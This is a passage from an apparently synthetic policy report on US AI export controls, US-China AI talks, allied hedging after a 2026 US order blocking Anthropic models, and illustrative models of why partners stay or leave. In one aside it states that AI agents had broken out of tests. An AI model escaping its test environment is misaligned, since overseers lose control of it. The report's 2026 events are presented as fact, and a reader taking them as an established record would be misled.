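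Another argument for controls is that they give American developers time to be cautious. A developer with a long lead over its Chinese rivals can delay a dangerous model for a few months, but one that is level with them will be afraid to. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent similarly calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But a lead helps only if companies use it to slow down, and China has no reason to welcome an arrangement that requires it to stay behind.

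Neither side's argument fits the record very well. The controls were already in force when the Geneva talks took place, when those talks lapsed and when new talks began in 2026, so they cannot fully explain any of these events. The models, however, had changed by 2026. AI agents had broken out of tests, and openly published Chinese models had become powerful enough to worry Bessent and, if he is right, Beijing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

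That leaves room for an agreement that requires neither side to give up any compute, such as a promise to call. The controls are more likely to hinder talks when the two governments have to decide what to disclose in the call, and there is no public sign that they have reached that point. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects the fate of their tariff truce to depend on that meeting, and the AI dialogue is part of the same trade consultations.

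## What made arrangements last or fail when compute was contested

None of the eight cases clearly passes all four tests of durability. Most either survived the change of government in January 2025 or began after it. Far fewer kept their original content, and there is very little evidence of anyone keeping a promise once it required a significant sacrifice.

| Arrangement | Change of government | Continued activity | Unchanged content | Word kept at a cost |
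|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House company pledges | Never revoked | No joint activity | Same text, though companies could argue that parts have expired | No public evidence |
| G7 code and Seoul commitments | Survived | Company reports and safety frameworks | Several companies made pledges to pause conditional | Weak: OpenAI paused some training, but after a security incident |
| Declarations between governments | The US opposed texts close to ones it had backed | Summits and scientific reports | Safety had almost gone by New Delhi | No clear case |
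| US-China talks | Lapsed, then restarted in 2026 | Meetings, but no public sign of a working channel | Widened from nuclear decisions to AI incidents | Untested |
| Testing network | Survived with all ten members | Meetings, joint tests, first guidance | Narrowed from safety risks to measurement | Doubtful: the US restricted its own institute's public reports |
| Diffusion Rule and chip deals | Rule abandoned; deals came later | Rule never enforced; licences issued to the UAE | Rule mostly repealed; UAE terms improved | G42 gave up Chinese hardware, before the deals |
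| Pax Silica | Too new | More members, no confirmed spending from its fund | Added statements on regulation and infrastructure | Untested |
| June 2026 order | Too new | Lifted after 18 days | Commitments from Anthropic replaced the ban | Anthropic obeyed at a high price, under threat of penalties |

The last column shows two real sacrifices, G42 dropping established suppliers and Anthropic withdrawing its best models from all its customers. In both cases the United States could withhold something or impose a penalty, and neither company was acting to honour a declaration.

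### Why the technical work lasted

The testing network and the OECD's reporting scheme have staff, and they produce work that members can use regardless of their views on AI regulation. A government that left the network would save almost nothing and would lose its say in how other countries test models.

According to the legal scholars Guzman and Meyer, states sometimes choose non-binding agreements because they only need to solve a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Once everyone knows the common answer, nobody gains by departing from it. This explanation fits the network well, because agreeing on shared test settings is close to a problem of this kind. A pledge to pause development is different because a company can gain by breaking it while its rivals keep theirs.

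Governments could easily keep or ignore agreements that consisted only of a text. For example, no president had to repeal the Bletchley Declaration, which mattered mainly because of its follow-up work.

Access to chips changed behaviour more than any written commitment did, but the terms of access also changed fastest. The most demanding arrangements depended on decisions in Washington, so the ones that lasted best were those that demanded the least.

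Eight cases and one change of government are too few to show whether an arrangement's form or its subject made it last. The network may have lasted because it has staff, or because few politicians care about test settings. Compute was not always the cause of failure. The Trump administration would probably have refused to sign in Paris even if chips had been plentiful.

### Why governments leave out the penalties

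A commitment is credible if others can see that whoever made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Guzman writes that states can increase what they would lose by signing a formal treaty, accepting compulsory dispute settlement, or setting up monitoring. None of the international commitments in this report uses a formal treaty or compulsory dispute settlement. The OECD scheme is a weak form of monitoring because no one checks the reports it collects.

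States routinely leave these devices out, often for good reasons. International lawyers call an agreement "soft law" if it is weak on at least one of three scales: how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much power it gives an outside body to interpret it. Soft law is easier to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty. It also lets states adjust when nobody knows how a technology will develop, as was the case with AI in 2023.

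Guzman and Meyer also argue that sanctions between states usually leave the two sides worse off in total, whereas a fine within a country moves money from one party to another. If the United States stops selling chips to a country that broke a promise, Nvidia loses a customer and the country loses its data centre. Harder law deters more breaches, but each breach that still happens does more damage.

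The Diffusion Rule scored very high on precision and was legally binding on buyers, but it gave no outside body any authority, so the US government could drop it at will. For a buyer planning a data centre, that risk mattered more than the precision of the quotas.

### Control of a hub

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how one country comes to have this much power over others. Users prefer the network that everyone else already uses, and private companies save money by routing traffic through a few central points. Over time, most connections run through a small number of hubs, many of them in the United States. Nobody designed these hubs as weapons, but a government with legal authority over one can use it in two ways.

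The first is the panopticon effect, in which the government collects information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman named it after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. The second is the chokepoint effect, in which the government cuts others off from the hub. Both require suitable domestic laws and agencies as well as a hub.

"Weaponized Interdependence" mainly examined the internet and the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The 2019 paper concluded that the United States could gather information through its internet companies but had no legal means of making them cut off other countries. For AI, that gap has at least partly closed, because the Commerce Department used export law to force such a cutoff in June 2026, on a contested legal theory. The customer checks in the November rule on remote access also provide a way to gather information,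 which the paper calls a "panopticon" effect.

The theory also has limits that apply to AI. Farrell and Newman point out that oil is hard to weaponise in this way because it has many sellers and no single point of control. Openly published models are more like oil than like a bank messaging system. Cody draws a similar argument from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. By 1996 the government had found that it could not contain published mathematics and had moved most commercial encryption to lighter controls. Advanced chips, by contrast, still come from very few factories.

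On this account, states stay in such a network only while the benefits to them outweigh the drawbacks. Following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, Farrell and Newman think a real break is most likely to come from US allies leaving, because allies control some hubs themselves or could build alternatives. The Dutch and South Korean positions in the chip supply chain make this a practical possibility.

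### Threats and assurances

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target believes that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro take this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and build on it in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A state's power makes its threats more believable but makes its promises to spare those who comply less believable, because a very strong state can always make further demands. They argue that such a state needs a reputation for restraint.

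Researchers tested this with a survey in which Americans read about an imaginary dispute with China, varying how powerful China was and how it had behaved after earlier demands. More power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. People were more willing to accept the demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Because the respondents were ordinary citizens imagining a crisis rather than officials negotiating over chips, the experiment is better evidence for the logic than for how any government would behave.

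In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma and writes that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time.

The June 2026 order contained a clear threat and no assurance for allied users. A hospital in Canada, for example, had done nothing to cause the order and could do nothing to end it, while Anthropic could act to end it and did. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* notes that the order also came within ten days of the voluntary framework. That timing did not help the US government build a reputation for restraint.

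### A partner's choice in numbers

A simple model makes the argument easier to follow. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real country.

Suppose a partner gains 100 from access to American chips and models, and pays 20 to meet the US conditions. If it leaves, it can get 60 elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that it keeps its access. It pays the 20 either way, so it stays if

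100*p* − 20 ≥ 60, which means *p* ≥ 80%.

If better Chinese chips and open models raise the value of the outside option to 70, the chance of keeping access that a partner needs in order to stay rises to 90%. A partner that puts its chance at 85% would now leave, although it would have stayed in the first case and the United States had done nothing new.

A sudden cut-off affects the other side of the inequality by lowering *p*. A cut-off or a better outside option may not be enough on its own to make a partner leave. Suppose a partner initially estimates *p* at 90%, so that staying is worth 70 and leaving is worth 60. If a cut-off lowers its estimate to 82%, staying is worth 62, which is still more than 60. If the outside option rises to 68 without a cut-off, staying is still worth more, at 70. If both happen, staying is worth 62 and leaving is worth 68, so the partner leaves. So even if every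 partner stays after one cut-off, that is poor evidence that they will stay after the next, because their alternatives may have improved in between.

Assurances matter because a partner may want American access and still refuse to meet the conditions. With the same numbers, it will accept the burden of 20 only if complying raises its chance of keeping access by at least 20 percentage points. If compliant and non-compliant countries face the same risk of a cut-off, complying burdens the partner without making its access any safer, however frightening the threat.

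So far the partner can only stay or leave. In practice it can also stay and build a backup. Suppose a backup costs 5 and would be worth 40 after a cut-off:

| Chance of keeping access | Stay without a backup | Stay with a backup | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75 | 72 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| 70% | 50 | 57 | 60 |

Independent compute is a partner's best choice as a backup when its confidence is between 75% and 87.5%. A more confident partner stays without a backup, and a less confident one leaves. The backup keeps the partner in the arrangement at levels of risk where it would otherwise leave, so spending on independent compute is not a sign that a country is about to withdraw.

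Unlike partners in the model, real partners can't calculate *p*, and they need years to switch suppliers. Many also depend on the United States for defence, which gives them a much stronger reason to stay than anything to do with AI. The outside option is uncertain too, since a Chinese supplier could also cut them off. The model treats US behaviour as fixed, although partners can bargain over it.

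### Hedging that was already under way

Much of what people cite as a reaction to the June 2026 cut-off began earlier, most clearly in China. Farrell and Newman say China began a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips after the US decided in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, four years before the controls on AI chips. US pressure caused this hedging, but over telecoms rather than AI.

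Judging by Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output, Chinese chips are not yet a serious alternative to US ones for most countries, because China can barely supply itself.

European distrust goes back further. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls serving as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Customers looked for European data centres, and Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

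Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, which are meant to give a country its own AI. Nearly all of these projects must have begun before the order, because Kerry's article came out on 1 July, less than three weeks after it. RUSI names several regional language models of this kind, including Latin America's Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION.

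RUSI also describes the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package and a British industry plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, both new in June. Governments and large defence contractors take more than a few days to draft such plans, so the cut-off probably brought them more publicity but didn't cause them.

These programmes offer only partial protection. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips keeps running if Washington blocks an American model or cloud service, and it can run open models for years. But it needs a US licence or an exemption to get the next generation of chips. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

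### What changed after the cut-off

The evidence that attitudes changed is stronger than the evidence that behaviour did. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". At a meeting in July, participants told Tanner and colleagues that many governments in Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

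Open models from China are the most practical alternative. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer them "at least on the margin" after the order. Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, compared the trend to Huawei's spread through cheap telecoms equipment, because China offers models and often the infrastructure at little or no cost.

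Her comparison also suggests price as an explanation. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen was already the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Participants at the July meeting said that several firms were mixing American and Chinese models, or turning to Chinese ones where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Nobody has published figures that separate customers who left because of the order from those who wanted a cheaper product.

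The supply of open models may not last either. Tanner's participants saw Chinese developers moving towards staged and partly closed releases under commercial pressure. A government can keep a model it has already downloaded, but a copy from 2026 will look very outdated by 2028.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization adds less to countries' alternatives to US-led arrangements than its name suggests. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, almost a year before the cut-off. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reported that China's top diplomat called for such a body the same week G7 leaders discussed who should get American models. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

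No Western countries and few African ones signed. Participants at the July meeting thought it was for show and did not produce clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by publishing models than through diplomacy. A government can belong to both camps' organisations, so joining the Chinese one does not show that it is leaving the American one.

The EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica in late June, while the order still blocked them from Anthropic's models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, the Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to join and to work with American technology where possible, and added, "We'll build around what we can't." This response corresponds to the middle row of the table above.

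The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that Europe will move national security data to home-grown systems in stages while businesses keep using American technology. It cites decisions by the French and German domestic intelligence agencies to replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company. France announced its switch in June 2026, but agencies take a long time to choose such suppliers, so the switch is weak evidence about the effects of the Anthropic order.

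### Two views of conditional access

Supporters of conditional access can argue that it provides the enforcement that soft law lacks. A country that breaks a promise about chip security loses access to chips, without any ruling from an international court. The conditions also cover details that declarations never mention, such as alarm response times and who owns a customer. The supporters' best evidence is G42's decision to phase out Chinese hardware.

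Kerry argues the reverse, that the June order branded allies as adversaries and would lead them to do the same. The order also undercut the administration's own export plans. Its programme for selling packages of American AI offers selected companies faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). But faster reviews do little for foreign customers if Washington can switch off a model included in their package.

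The Snowden affair, which Kerry uses as a parallel, only partly fits this argument. It did lasting damage to trust and led to years of litigation. Yet more than a decade later, five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Europe is still asking for access to American models. Customers who resent a supplier don't leave if they have no better option. The danger for Washington is that open models are now much closer substitutes than any European alternative was in 2013.

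The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different actions. A partner has a reason to comply with conditions it knows in advance and can meet, but a reason to build a backup if it is cut off for something unrelated to its conduct. G42 faced conditions of that kind, while allied users of Fable 5 faced a cut-off. Singapore's case is closer to the cut-off, because the new licences also cover local companies that had followed the rules.

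The record so far supports the critics on hedging, but not a prediction that allies will leave soon. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati official who had asked that partners share in setting standards, described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He thought it was too early to tell how the Anthropic order would affect that aim.

### Notice before a cut-off

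A notice period would give partners time to move their work to another model or supplier. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that notice lets a partner without a backup salvage 20 after losing access. The partner would then need only a 75% chance of keeping access to stay, instead of 80%. That is a useful gain, and a notice period puts very little burden on the United States in ordinary cases.

Requiring a month's notice does much more harm in an emergency. If officials believe that a model is helping attackers, the notice gives the attackers another month to use it. Any workable rule would need an exception for urgent threats, and Commerce would have used that exception on 12 June. Two smaller limits would still work in an emergency. The order could expire after, say, two weeks unless officials renewed it, and officials could have to give allied governments written reasons within days.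 Commerce already writes expiry dates into some of its permissions, including G42's.

Companies can also offer assurances. RUSI notes that Microsoft promised in its European Digital Commitments to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. The promise makes a cut-off more troublesome for Washington, but Microsoft would probably have to obey the order during the court case.

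### Guaranteed access for allied testers

The June restrictions reportedly also applied to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The institute had helped test the model's safeguards, so the order excluded some of the few foreigners who could have assessed whether the danger was real.

Kerry wants the United States to work with trusted partners on safety reviews, including reviews of the leading models, through the network of institutes. This is the most promising of the proposals because few people are involved, they already handle sensitive material, and their access adds little to the risk that foreigners will misuse a model. Commerce could write a standing exemption for named institutes into its rules, so that a future order would not apply to them by default.

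RUSI helps to define what such a guarantee should cover by distinguishing access for governments, for independent evaluators and for the defenders who fix software flaws. It also points out that there is still no shared definition of "sufficient" access for evaluators. An institute that can only send questions to a finished product will miss problems it could find by testing the model with its safeguards switched off.

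A US exemption would allow a company to share its models but would not require it to, as the British institute found with Mythos 5.1. RUSI also says developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

The G7's idea of "trusted partners" is broader but less certain. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the scheme would cover only a limited number of partners. A short list would reassure the countries on it and give the others a stronger reason to seek access elsewhere.

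### Checks on where chips are

The Diffusion Rule's method of timing signals between a data centre and nearby servers would let a country prove that its chips had not moved. Washington could then allow more chip sales to Malaysia or Brazil without having to trust local paperwork, and honest buyers would no longer be penalised for smuggling nearby.

A location check does not show who is using the chip, so the United States would still need the customer checks in the November rule. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that the second phase of the Panama cargo-tracking project includes India and Indonesia, but cargo records end once the goods reach the warehouse.

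These checks could make matters worse for the buyer. They give Washington more information (the panopticon effect), and a buyer may fear that a chip able to report its position could also receive an order to shut down. The checks would help to keep partners only if the United States offered something in return, such as a licence that continues automatically while the chips pass the checks. The United States would then treat compliant and non-compliant countries differently, as the model requires.

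### A forum with something to bargain with

The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group that would settle disputes over access before they lead to cut-offs. It considers existing international export control bodies too slow because they have many members and decide by consensus. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further and asked for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules and organised access to advanced models. All three companies would gain from a system that let them sell to allies without sudden interruptions.

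A working group that can only discuss an order after Commerce has issued it would change little. Allies would have more influence if the group also covered what they can withhold. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential to the chip supply chain, and that controls on frontier AI can't work without them. If each side could seriously hurt the other, each would have a reason to give notice before acting. This leverage would also make disputes more dangerous, and it would work only if the allies acted together, which European governments have often found difficult.

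Partners would also have more reason to stay if they gained more from the arrangement. Bean argues that Pax Silica needs visible projects by its first anniversary, 12 December 2026, such as investments, contracts to buy minerals or money from Congress. In the model, raising the partner's gain from 100 to 110 lowers the threshold from 80% to about 73%, a larger improvement than the notice period gives. Larger gains are also slower and more expensive to deliver, because they require building facilities such as refineries.
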